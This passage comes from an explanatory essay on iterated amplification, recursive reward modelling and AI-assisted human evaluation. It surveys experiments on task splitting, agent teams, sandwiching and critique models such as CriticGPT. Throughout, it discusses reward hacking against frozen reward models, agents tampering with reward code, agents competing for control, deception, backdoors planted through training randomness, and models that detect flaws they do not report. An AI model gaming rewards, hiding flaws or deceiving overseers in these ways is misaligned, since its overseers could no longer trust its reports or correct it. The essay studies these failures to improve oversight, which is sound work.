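| Classify and count nearly all entries | GPT-5 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Combine facts from 1,000 documents | GPT-5 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
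| | Qwen3-Coder | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Answer questions about program code | GPT-5 | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

Much of the gain came at depth 0, because the model no longer had to read everything at once. On the documents, the models alone scored zero because the input didn't fit. Greater depth helped GPT-5 most on the task with pairs, where the work grows with the square of the input's size. That test had only 20 questions, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the scores rise at every level.

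Qwen3-Coder often did worse with more depth. It made many syntax errors in its code, and each extra level of calls gave it more chances to make them. So a deeper tree can help one model and harm another. This fits Christiano's guess that copies of a person aren't much use unless that person is above some threshold of ability.

Splitting a problem also turned out to be a separate skill from solving its parts. On a set of long problems whose parts depend on each other, the later model GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% alone and 50.6% with recursive calls. When the researchers added their own hints about how to break the problems down, it solved 65.6%. In chess, recursion without hints raised the score from 36.6% to 93%. But in mathematics it lowered the score from 26% to 5.6%, and adding the hints raised it to 32%.

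Models can learn some of this skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 recorded runs of Qwen3-Coder, and its scores on the four tasks rose by a median of 28%, although the runs came from unrelated tasks. In the 2018 algorithm's terms, this trains the predictor H′, not X, so the small model still has to make all the calls.

### Teams of agents against single agents

Many developers now build teams of AI agents, which use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks in many steps. Wentworth and Shah had argued about whether groups of copies would have the same problems as companies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using models by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving teams and single agents the same tools and instructions and roughly the same total computation.

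They tried four team designs. In the one most like IDA, a coordinator hands out subtasks and combines the results. The table compares this design, and the best of the four, with a single agent.

| Task | Single agent's score | Coordinated team | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
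| Fixing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −2.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −39.1% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%. Teams did 0.3% worse than single agents when averaged over all tasks and designs.

Financial analysis divides well because one agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a game of gathering and combining materials, a single agent can build a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place, and crafting. The coordinated team assigned one agent to handle the recipe, another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third to craft. Because computation was limited, messages between agents left less of it for planning.

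The worst design had agents work separately and then joined their outputs. It lost 70% in Minecraft and 35% in web research. Agents seem to need some way to compare or check their work before they combine it.

IDA doesn't require a team of copies to outperform a single agent using the same total computation, because ten copies may use ten times as much as one. A team that does worse than one agent when its members share that agent's budget might do better if each had a full budget. Splitting also only has to help on the tasks used to train the next model, so developers could leave out tasks that don't divide well, although these may include some they care about.

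Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent solved more than about 45% of a task, which is more troubling for repeated rounds. If the benefit of working together disappears as the model improves, amplification stops working on that task, and further progress has to come from harder ones. The 45% figure is a rough estimate. The statistical model behind it explained 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to, and the tests on software and command-line tasks used only 20 problems each.

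*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills came close to the performance of a team of agents while using far fewer tokens, which resembles what distillation is supposed to achieve. Once the library grew past a certain size, the agent began to choose the wrong skills, mainly when several were easy to confuse.

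### When the model splits and the person answers

In IDA, the person splits the question and the model answers the pieces. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, swap these roles. A user who knows little about software asks for a website, for instance one for sharing recipes. The system then works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into a tree of decisions, with branches such as core functions, business rules and visual design.
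2. At each leaf, it asks the user to select or rank a few options. The user can also reply that they don't care or don't know.
3. It summarises the answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.
4. When no decisions remain, it writes a detailed specification for the website.

The researchers wrote a hidden list of requirements for each of 37 websites and counted how many the specification met. Another language model mostly played the user. With GPT-5, the tree's specifications met 67% of the requirements, compared with 50.3% after an ordinary conversation and 48.1% when a coding tool wrote the specification without asking any questions.

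Zhou and colleagues emphasise a 54% gain with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the tree scored 55.4% and the conversation 35.9%. But the coding tool scored 46.4% without any questions, so the conversation lowered the score, and the tree's gain over no questions was about 19%. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, that gain was under 4%.

The simulated users were also given the hidden requirements. Real people often discover what they want only when they see a result, and they may reject a finished site after approving each part of it. Still, small choices seem to reveal more of what a user wants than an open conversation does. The person supplies the value judgements one at a time, roughly as Christiano and colleagues had hoped in the transit example. But the model decides which choices to offer and how they fit together, whereas IDA was supposed to learn human judgement from people making those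 decisions.

Splitting work with a language model may leave little for the person to do. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a Gemini model split questions into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to human raters. On a set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters only reviewed its work.

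Across nearly 4,000 questions on eight datasets, the majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. With help, the raters did better on questions that the model got right by itself, but their accuracy on those it got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The study didn't randomise who got help, so the help may not fully account for these differences.

### Reasoning models and iterated amplification

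The loop of amplification and distillation is now widely used in another form. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write a long chain of thought before they answer. The same model usually does better when it writes more, which is a kind of amplification. Developers then do a kind of distillation when they use the successful reasoning to train the model further, or to train its successor.

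Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) compares iterated distillation and amplification of language models to AlphaGo Zero, with long reasoning in place of the search. A model would work on many problems at length, a filter would keep the good solutions, and a new model would train on them. The cycle would then repeat.

Part of this is already routine, since later models learn from huge amounts of text written by earlier ones, including their reasoning, as Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* points out. A new model also learns from this text what kind of system it is supposed to be, so it tends to resemble the models before it.

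The training signal is where the two methods differ. In IDA, the answer that X learns to match depends on how a person splits the question and combines the replies. A reasoning model receives a question Q, writes a chain of thought z and then gives an answer y. In the simplest case, training maximises the average of

r(Q, y) = 1 if y passes a check, and 0 if it doesn't

The check might compare y with a known solution or run a program to see if it works. The reasoning z doesn't appear in r, so training reinforces whatever reasoning tends to come before correct answers, whether or not a person would find it sensible. This training also keeps the reasoning, whereas IDA discards the subquestions and teaches X to answer without them.

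This signal provides the outside objective that IDA lacks and addresses Yudkowsky's objection about the Go network. With a check on the final answer, developers can see whether longer deliberation still helps, and the model learns only from attempts that succeed. That is a large part of why the method works so well in mathematics and programming.

Developers also have a practical reason to prefer such checks. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* quotes the Chinese company DeepSeek, which decided against using a learned reward model for R1-Zero because, in large-scale training, the model being trained may find ways to exploit the reward model. This is also a warning for IDA, at least for the versions that train on approval, because IDA has to rely on learned stand-ins for human judgement.

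But the original argument for IDA's safety doesn't apply to training that rewards correct answers. It relied on people setting the standard for every small step, with HCH as the ideal. Training of this kind has no such ideal, and it belongs nearer the broad end of Cotra's spectrum, where people reward results.

The alignment researcher Abram Demski makes a similar case in *o1 is a bad idea*. A model that has mostly learned to imitate human text understands requests roughly as people mean them, and its written reasoning roughly means what it appears to mean. Training for correct answers weakens both properties. It can improve the reasoning, but also teach the model odd ways of prompting itself, or even a private language. Developers then depend more on specifying exactly the right reward.

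Several replies defended reasoning models. One commenter pointed out that o1 still seems to use its knowledge of ordinary language to choose its next step, and that there is too little data on ambitious real-world goals to train this away. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* is more hopeful and predicts that training will mostly reward the reasoning steps, not just the result. That would probably be safer, provided developers insist on reasoning in natural language. It would also bring the method closer to IDA, since someone has to judge which steps are good.

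Another commenter ranked the options by how safe they seemed. Lightly trained models that work together in a fixed structure, like those in most of the experiments on splitting, came first. Next came long reasoning with measures to keep it faithful, then long reasoning without them, and finally models that don't reason in words. The commenter expected the less safe options to be more capable, and so expected companies to move down the list. If so, IDA in its original form would not be competitive.

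The same commenter saw readable reasoning as a way to detect alignment failures rather than to achieve alignment. A developer who learns from a model's chain of thought that it is cheating still needs a better training signal. IDA's readable steps were supposed to supply that signal, because people produced or approved them.

None of this gives developers a way to check work on tasks beyond human scale. A program can test a proof but not a plan for a city's transport network. For such tasks, Forethought suggests using more computation on judging. A model could write many essays, edit them repeatedly, and keep those that score best for originality and insight. But a grader has to assign those scores, and the next model will learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is original or insightful.

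## How recursive reward modelling works

Before each round of training, recursive reward modelling tries to help the human judge better evaluate work that no program can check. Leike and colleagues designed it for results that people struggle to evaluate alone. These results may be very technical, such as machine code; very complex, such as a company's computer network; or slow to show their effects, such as a new gene in an ecosystem.

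Each round uses ordinary reward modelling, in which human feedback trains a reward model and the reward model's scores train an agent. The recursion comes from who helps with the feedback:

1. A person judges the behaviour of agent A₁ alone, and A₁ trains on the resulting reward model.
2. A₁ then helps the person to judge the results of a second agent, A₂.
3. In general, at step k, agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the person to judge the results of agent Aₖ.

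The assistant, Aₖ₋₁, might help the person by looking up relevant facts, summarising a large amount of data, explaining what is going on inside Aₖ, or solving a smaller problem that the person has split off. Aₖ₋₁ therefore learns a different task from Aₖ. For example, Aₖ might write software while Aₖ₋₁ looks for faults in it. The assistant's task also has to be simpler and narrower, because the person must be able to train it first.

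Leike and colleagues describe training the agents one after another because this is easier to follow. In practice, they think it might make more sense to train them all at once, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will have to judge. The agents could be copies of one model. As k grows, the person leaves more of the details of the judging to assistants.

The argument for safety resembles a proof by induction. People can align A₁ because they can judge its work, and if Aₖ₋₁ is aligned, it helps them align Aₖ. The argument only works if small mistakes by one agent don't lead to larger mistakes in the next, which Leike and colleagues leave as an open question.

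### Judging a fantasy novel

One of the paper's examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every judgement would take a person far too long, so assistants report on it. Leike and colleagues name four tasks for the assistants, and people would also use reward modelling to train the assistant for each task. The right-hand column lists possible ways to do this.

| Assistant's task | What a person could compare to train it |
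|---|---|
| Summarise the plot | Two summaries of a chapter that the person has read |
| Check spelling and grammar | Two lists of corrections to the same page |
| Summarise how the characters develop | Two accounts of a character, next to the scenes where the character appears |
| Assess how well the prose flows | Two assessments of the same few pages |

A summary of the whole plot covers too much text for the person to check directly, so they need another assistant to help check it, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment with books. A₁ then summarises chapters, A₂ summarises books and A₃ writes books.

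Training the novelist then goes as follows:

1. The novelist writes two novels.
2. The assistants report on both.
3. The person reads the reports, looks up any passages that seem doubtful, and chooses the better novel.
4. A reward model learns to predict such choices.
5. The novelist trains to score higher with the reward model, and writes new novels for the person to compare.

Each assistant deals with one aspect of the book and writes much less than a novel. Leike and colleagues think that most educated people could do these tasks, so here the assistants mainly save time.

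In their other example, which needs more expertise, an agent runs a series of experiments and writes a research paper, and a second agent reviews it. The reviewer checks whether the experiments were sound, whether the paper reports the results accurately, and whether it is clear, interesting and new. Leike and colleagues point out that scientists routinely review each other's papers with far less work than it takes to write them.

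### Why the evaluation has to cover everything

When the person splits up the evaluation, the parts have to cover every aspect that matters. Suppose the four assistants' reports on a novel x amount to the scores s₁ to s₄, and the person's overall judgement gives each of them some weight:

R(x) = w₁s₁(x) + w₂s₂(x) + w₃s₃(x) + w₄s₄(x)

Suppose also that nobody checks whether the story is original. R then doesn't measure originality, so the agent will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in R. It might copy an admired novel and change the names, which would score well on plot, grammar, characters and prose. A human novelist could cheat in the same way, but most have reasons not to, while the agent is guided only by R.

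To find missing aspects, Leike and colleagues suggest having A₂ propose how to split the evaluation and A₁ point out what the proposal leaves out. The person then only has to recognise that a suggested aspect matters. Feedback on a proposal could also depend on later real-world outcomes where possible.

Noticing missing evidence is probably harder than it sounds. Judges in Ought's film-review study often failed to do it, so a lot depends on whether A₁ can learn to find these gaps.

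### Can a model learn what people want?

The proposal assumes that a model can learn a person's intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

Leike and colleagues defend the assumption about intentions by pointing out that most people manage to learn what others want. This requires many fuzzy concepts, but machine learning has been used to learn such concepts before, such as what makes a cat look different from a dog. They also show that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves as intended. If H isn't empty, the agent that scores best on a function that rewards only histories in H will behave as intended. The argument is sound but doesn't help much in practice, since H may be far too complicated for a reward model to learn from a practical amount of feedback.

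Later evidence is more encouraging. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, written while he was working on alignment at OpenAI, Leike notes that language models already know a lot about human preferences before anyone gives them feedback. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions, with only about 50,000 comparisons. People's ratings of its answers improved as much as if the model had become over 100 times larger. However, people could judge these tasks without help, and the raters' preferences were also the measure of success.

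### What happened when the reward model stopped learning

Even an accurate reward model can fail once an agent optimises against it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested this on nine video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). The agents never saw the score. They first imitated an expert player, then trained on a reward model that had learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long.

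If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to two clips, its predicted probability that the judge prefers clip 1 is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

For example, if R₁ is larger than R₂ by 1, the model predicts that the judge will choose clip 1 about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the judge's choices. In most runs the judge was a program that chose whichever clip had earned more points, which let the researchers compare the learned reward with the true one. The longest training schedule used 6,800 comparisons.

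The reward model normally kept learning while the agent played. In a separate test, the researchers froze the finished reward model from their most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. This should have made learning easier, but the new agents did no better than the originals in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. They found behaviour that the reward model wrongly scored highly, so their predicted reward rose sharply while their real score collapsed.

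When the reward model keeps learning, the judge sees reward hacking soon after it becomes common and marks it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. In normal training, the score still sometimes dropped for a while, especially when some of the labels were wrong.

Human judges did about as well as the program in most games, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating something useless instead of exploring as the judges wanted.

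So continued feedback can correct a reward model, provided the judge recognises the exploit. The program always could, because it knew the true score. A person judging a company's network might miss the exploit, and more feedback would then increase the reward for it. The person therefore needs Aₖ₋₁ to help judge the network.

Ongoing feedback also comes only after the agent has done something wrong. That is harmless in an Atari game, but not when a cooking robot uses a poisonous ingredient. Leike and colleagues suggest asking people about hypothetical outcomes in advance and training a separate model to block unacceptable actions.

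### Finding and checking

To support the assumption that judging is easier than doing, Leike and colleagues draw an analogy with logic. In ordinary reward modelling, an agent proposes some behaviour x and a person checks whether it meets a condition φ. This is like trying to show that

∃x φ(x)

which means that there is an x for which φ(x) is true. Adding an assistant is like adding a second quantifier:

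∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Some problems require finding an x for which φ(x, y) is true for every y. For example, x could be a program for sorting lists, y could be a list, and φ(x, y) could mean that the program sorts that list correctly. A person can check one list but not all of them, so one agent, A₂, writes the program and another, A₁, looks for a list on which it fails. The person can judge both agents by checking the list A₁ finds. A₁ did well if the program fails on it, and A₂ did well if A₁ can't find such a list. With k levels of agents, people can tackle problems with k alternating quantifiers.

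The claim "for every y" is then only as reliable as A₁'s search, because a poor search can miss a counterexample that exists. The analogy also fits an assistant that hunts for bugs better than one that summarises a novel's plot, because summarising doesn't involve looking for a counterexample.

Leike and colleagues conclude that recursive reward modelling might cover a very wide range of tasks, because mathematicians can write nearly every formal statement they care about with a finite number of alternating quantifiers. But they also point out that many of these statements are about infinitely many objects, which no agent can search through, and that nobody knows how to write down φ for a good novel.

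Their other conclusion concerns P and NP. If x has a limited length and φ is quick to check, problems of the form ∃x φ(x) belong to NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but not quick to find. If P and NP were equal, every solution that is quick to check would also be quick to find, at least in theory. The same would hold for problems with any fixed number of further quantifiers, and this support for the assumption would disappear.

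Nobody has proved either answer, but in October 2026 an AI system at OpenAI narrowed the presumed gap with a result about 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. A 3-SAT problem has n variables that can be true or false, and a list of conditions. Each condition gives required values for three variables, and at least one of the three must have its required value. Checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list, whereas trying every combination can take 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, introduced in 1999, held that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero.

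OpenAI's algorithm refutes this, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

steps. The exponent now grows more slowly than n, but only just. Leaving aside the constant hidden in the O and using logarithms to base 2, the fraction that multiplies n is still about 0.97 for a million variables, and about 0.46 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. For 3-SAT to be in P, the whole exponent would have to grow no faster than log n.

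The algorithm doesn't help with NP in general either. The best methods for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, because turning it into a 3-SAT problem adds too many variables. Fortnow notes that solving every problem in NP in less than exponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm far faster than this one.

The refutation does weaken one common reason for believing that P and NP differ, that many people have looked for fast algorithms and failed. They had also failed to find a faster algorithm for 3-SAT until an AI system did. According to another post on the same blog, *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a more convincing reason is that a fast algorithm for this one kind of problem would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. The new result doesn't affect that reason. In *Uneasy Lies the Head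 that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he still believes P and NP differ, and that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

Even a proof of whether P equals NP might not matter much for recursive reward modelling. Fortnow notes that P and NP could be equal but the algorithm could be too slow to use, or they could differ while existing programs work well on the problems people care about. He also predicts, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the new algorithm will never beat the methods people already use for such problems. The theory compares how the effort of finding a solution and the effort of checking one grow with the size of the problem. Whether an assisted person can judge a particular AI system's work is a question about people, so evidence from ordinary life is probably more relevant.

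### Is judging really easier than doing?

Leike gives several examples to support the claim that evaluating work is easier than doing it. Sports spectators who could never play at a professional level can still tell who is winning. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one. Companies put far less effort into evaluating employees than the employees put into their jobs, and if these evaluations produced no useful information, companies that skipped them would do better.

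His most precise example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review. The committees still agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions, and they agreed 94% of the time on accepting the highest-rated papers.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a selective conference rejects most papers. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both might miss the same flaw. The 94% is better evidence that reviewers can recognise very good work in a small fraction of the time it takes to produce.

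Judging a result is not always easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues mentioned yes-or-no questions, where giving an answer takes no effort. They argued that judging becomes the easier task again if the person also asks for an explanation. Leike later added signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate, and encrypted pictures, which are easy to make but very hard to recognise. He also pointed to food supplements, because buyers can't test them without a laboratory and the market is full of poor ones.

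Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, considers the supplements closer to the typical case. He expects that if he closely studied almost any object in his house, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. For example, a desk and screen may be at slightly the wrong height. He adjusts his neck without thinking, it hurts hours later, and he doesn't know why. Buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI systems to get similar results, because they don't know what to pay attention to.

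Several readers replied that this shows only that judging isn't easy, while the claim was that judging is easier than doing. Someone who overlooks a fridge's flaws would have even more trouble building a better fridge. That seems right, and it explains why people are better off buying things than making everything themselves.

But Wentworth argues more narrowly that if people won't survive using an AI system unless it has some property, and they can't check that property, they can't safely delegate the work of providing it, no matter how many other properties they can check. Their inability to do the work themselves doesn't make delegating it safer.

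Software can be easy or hard to check, depending on what is being checked. Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while checking whether it works is quick. Checking whether it is secure is harder, because a single weakness is enough for an attacker, so the reviewer has to rule out all of them.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike explained that people are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second model acts as an assistant and points to a possible bug, it is much easier to decide whether the bug is real. The person then doesn't have to search the whole program. Critics reply that confirming individual bugs doesn't show that none are left. To conclude that a program is safe, the person has to trust that the assistant would have found any remaining bugs.

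Another reply is that the person can reject whatever is hard to judge. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, but someone who needs a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously do so. This could work for much of what people want from AI systems, but it means rejecting good work that nobody can explain, which makes the method less competitive.

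Both sides agree that judging gets harder when the author wants to deceive. Leike gives the example of a backdoor that someone can plant in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick will miss it. Leike concedes that if reviewers can't run suspicious code, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than evaluating it. Peer reviewers and employers rarely face anything this hostile, so his everyday examples are weak evidence about such cases.

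Mathematics now offers a test with systems that surpass people. OpenAI's release of over 700 AI-written papers in October 2026 included a proof of the unique games conjecture, listed in *Open No More* (2026), which a proof checker could verify. Without such a checker, judging a proof can be slow. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of a difficult proof, but being unable to explain the idea behind it. He gave up on fully understanding some later proofs. He now recommends that readers ask an AI system for help when they get stuck, which is close to the help evaluators get from AI in recursive reward modelling.

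Leike says that recursive reward modelling won't scale indefinitely, and that it only has to work long enough to supervise AI systems that do alignment research. He adds that if people couldn't judge such research at all, human researchers would be in trouble too, because whoever solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. That is a fair point about honest colleagues, but it is less reassuring when the research comes from an AI system that has become good at passing reviews through training.

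### How it differs from imitative amplification

Leike and colleagues call recursive reward modelling an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling as the distillation step. Many people use the older name only for the version in which a model imitates the amplified system. The two differ in what people delegate and in what the model tries to achieve:

| | Imitative amplification | Recursive reward modelling |
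|---|---|---|
| Work for the assistants | Answering parts of the question | Judging parts of the result |
| What the person provides | Subquestions and a final answer | A judgement of the result |
| What training optimises | Similarity to the assisted person's answer | The reward model's score |
| Ideal that training approaches | HCH, made up only of people | A tree of people and reward-trained agents |

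In the fantasy novel example, imitative amplification requires the person and the assistants to write the book, perhaps by dividing it into chapters and scenes, and the model learns to write what they would have written. If they can't write a good novel together, the model can't learn to do so from them. Recursive reward modelling only requires them to recognise a good novel.

This also spares people from working out which of the novelist's choices led to the result. A clue in chapter 2 may not matter until chapter 20. Someone approving each page separately might see no point in the clue, but if the finished book scores well, reinforcement learning can trace the success back to it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* therefore expects recursive reward modelling to find long-term strategies that short-term approval wouldn't encourage, as well as ideas no person would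 have had.

The strengths of training with a reward are also risks. An agent that plans for a distant reward can plan to get it by means that nobody wanted. When a model instead learns to imitate a person's answer, anything the person forgot to consider makes the answer worse, but training doesn't push the model to exploit the omission. An agent trained with a reward searches for high scores, so it will exploit any omission that raises its score.

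The agent might interfere with the process that computes the reward, for example by changing the reward model's code or the human feedback. A more accurate reward model wouldn't prevent this, so developers would also need secure software and hardware. In Super Mario World, a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, and an agent could in theory use this to give itself a higher score. Leike and colleagues consider such examples somewhat contrived and aren't sure how much the problem will matter in practice.

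It is also harder to say what the training leads to. As with approval-based amplification, the ideal includes agents as well as people, and Hubinger points out that nobody knows exactly what even one round of reward modelling converges to. If these agents have different preferences about the final result, they might compete for control of the tree, which would make the system less useful as well as less safe.

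Checking the agents for deception may be harder too. One approach is to verify that a model is myopic, meaning that it picks each output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's answer, and ignores the consequences. An agent trained to write a successful novel can't be myopic about each sentence. At best, overseers could check that it doesn't plan beyond the current novel, which Hubinger thinks could be much harder. But reward modelling may be better than imitation at teaching assistants to inspect other models, and such assistants would make deception easier to catch.

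## Experiments on AI help for human evaluators

Recursive reward modelling works only if help from AI assistants makes people's judgements more accurate. Researchers can test this without training a whole chain of agents. They need a task that the participants can't judge well on their own but that someone else can, so that they can check whether the help improved the participants' judgements.

### Sandwiching

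Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2018 summary of IDA, proposed a solution in 2021 called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or their writings. Experts check the result only at the end.

Cotra's example is medical advice. GPT-3 had absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with plenty of debunked studies and social media posts. The non-experts would have to get it to give only sound advice, and they could not consult a doctor or a textbook. If they failed, they could change their method and try again on another task. The aim is a method that works the first time, because people supervising a system that surpasses everyone will have no experts to check with.

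In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. Some participants answered exam questions from the MMLU collection. Others answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

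| | Exam questions | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates, no time limit) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone, and much higher than they did by themselves. They worked out their own ways of questioning it. Some asked about each answer choice separately, as a true-or-false question, and restarted the conversation each time so that the model's earlier replies couldn't influence the next one. For questions about the stories, they asked the model for quotations and then looked them up.

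Participants also became too confident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right. They sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible because they didn't know enough to check them.

The experiment was also small and easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which methods worked. The results come from four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each group who did better alone than the model did. The exclusions were reasonable because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but they also removed the people the model was least likely to help.

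Wentworth likes sandwiching as an experiment but thinks its results are predictable, because clients and lawyers have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but neither has much of the other's knowledge. Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better contract than an ordinary owner working with a lawyer. He has seen the same thing with product designers who depend on programmers, and with people who take out a mortgage with the help of a well-meaning salesman. Solving the problem would be worth a lot of money, yet nobody has found a general solution.

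One reader replied that sandwiching can test any method of oversight, so it doesn't assume that a particular method will work. Another thought the contract example mainly shows how hard it is for two people to communicate. This reader expected human-AI teams to pass through three stages. At first the AI would help only a little, then the team would do better than either the person or the AI alone, and finally the person would only make the AI's better suggestions worse.

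The 2022 scores are compatible with Wentworth's view, since the teams still did worse than the experts. But every question had a fixed answer, so participants never had to explain what they wanted, which is the difficult part of writing a contract. The scores are therefore better evidence of whether people can draw on a model's knowledge than of whether they can get it to do what they mean.

### Critiques of summaries

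An assistant can also help by pointing out flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write summaries and to criticise them. In one example, a story about a kind king turns out to be set in the video game Minecraft. The summary places it in a medieval kingdom, and a useful critique points out the mistake.

People then listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. They listed about 50% more when they had eight of the model's critiques to choose from. They might simply have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to detect. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote these summaries considered 73% of the unassisted critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the extra critiques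 were about as good as the others.

Even with help, readers missed more than half of the planted flaws. People could also do the task in about ten minutes by reading carefully, and the model had learned from the same group of people how to write critiques. So the help made up for inattention, whereas recursive reward modelling needs help that makes up for missing knowledge or ability.

Saunders and colleagues also asked whether a model points out all the flaws it can detect. They compared three ways of getting an answer from the same model:

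1. Take one answer at random.
2. Take two answers and keep the one that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
3. Take two answers, have the model criticise both, and keep the one with the less serious flaws, as judged by a person.

If the second method gives better answers than the third, the model can detect problems that it doesn't describe. The second method did better on summaries and 3-SAT problems. With summaries, the gap was about the same size in small and large models. The third method did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions, possibly because the model could suggest possible flaws for someone else to check.

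A gap can arise even when the model has found no specific flaw to report. For example, it might rate a summary as poor because the writing style matches that of someone whose summaries are often poor. But an overseer can act only on the flaws that the model points out, so as models get larger, the usefulness of their critiques may grow more slowly than their ability to detect errors.

### Critiques of code

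Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. Most of the training worked like this:

1. A contractor hides a subtle bug in ChatGPT's code and describes it as a reviewer would.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
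3. The contractor ranks several critiques of the code.
4. CriticGPT trains on these rankings through reward modelling.

Contractors may be unable to check an obscure criticism of ordinary code, or to notice what a critique has missed. If they planted a bug in the code themselves, they know at least one thing a good critique should mention. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote their own reviews, spending about 50 minutes on each. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code where the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes rather than planted, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time.

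OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor checked the answer again and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second contractors who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT therefore found real errors in data that OpenAI was already using.

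Critics also invent bugs. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

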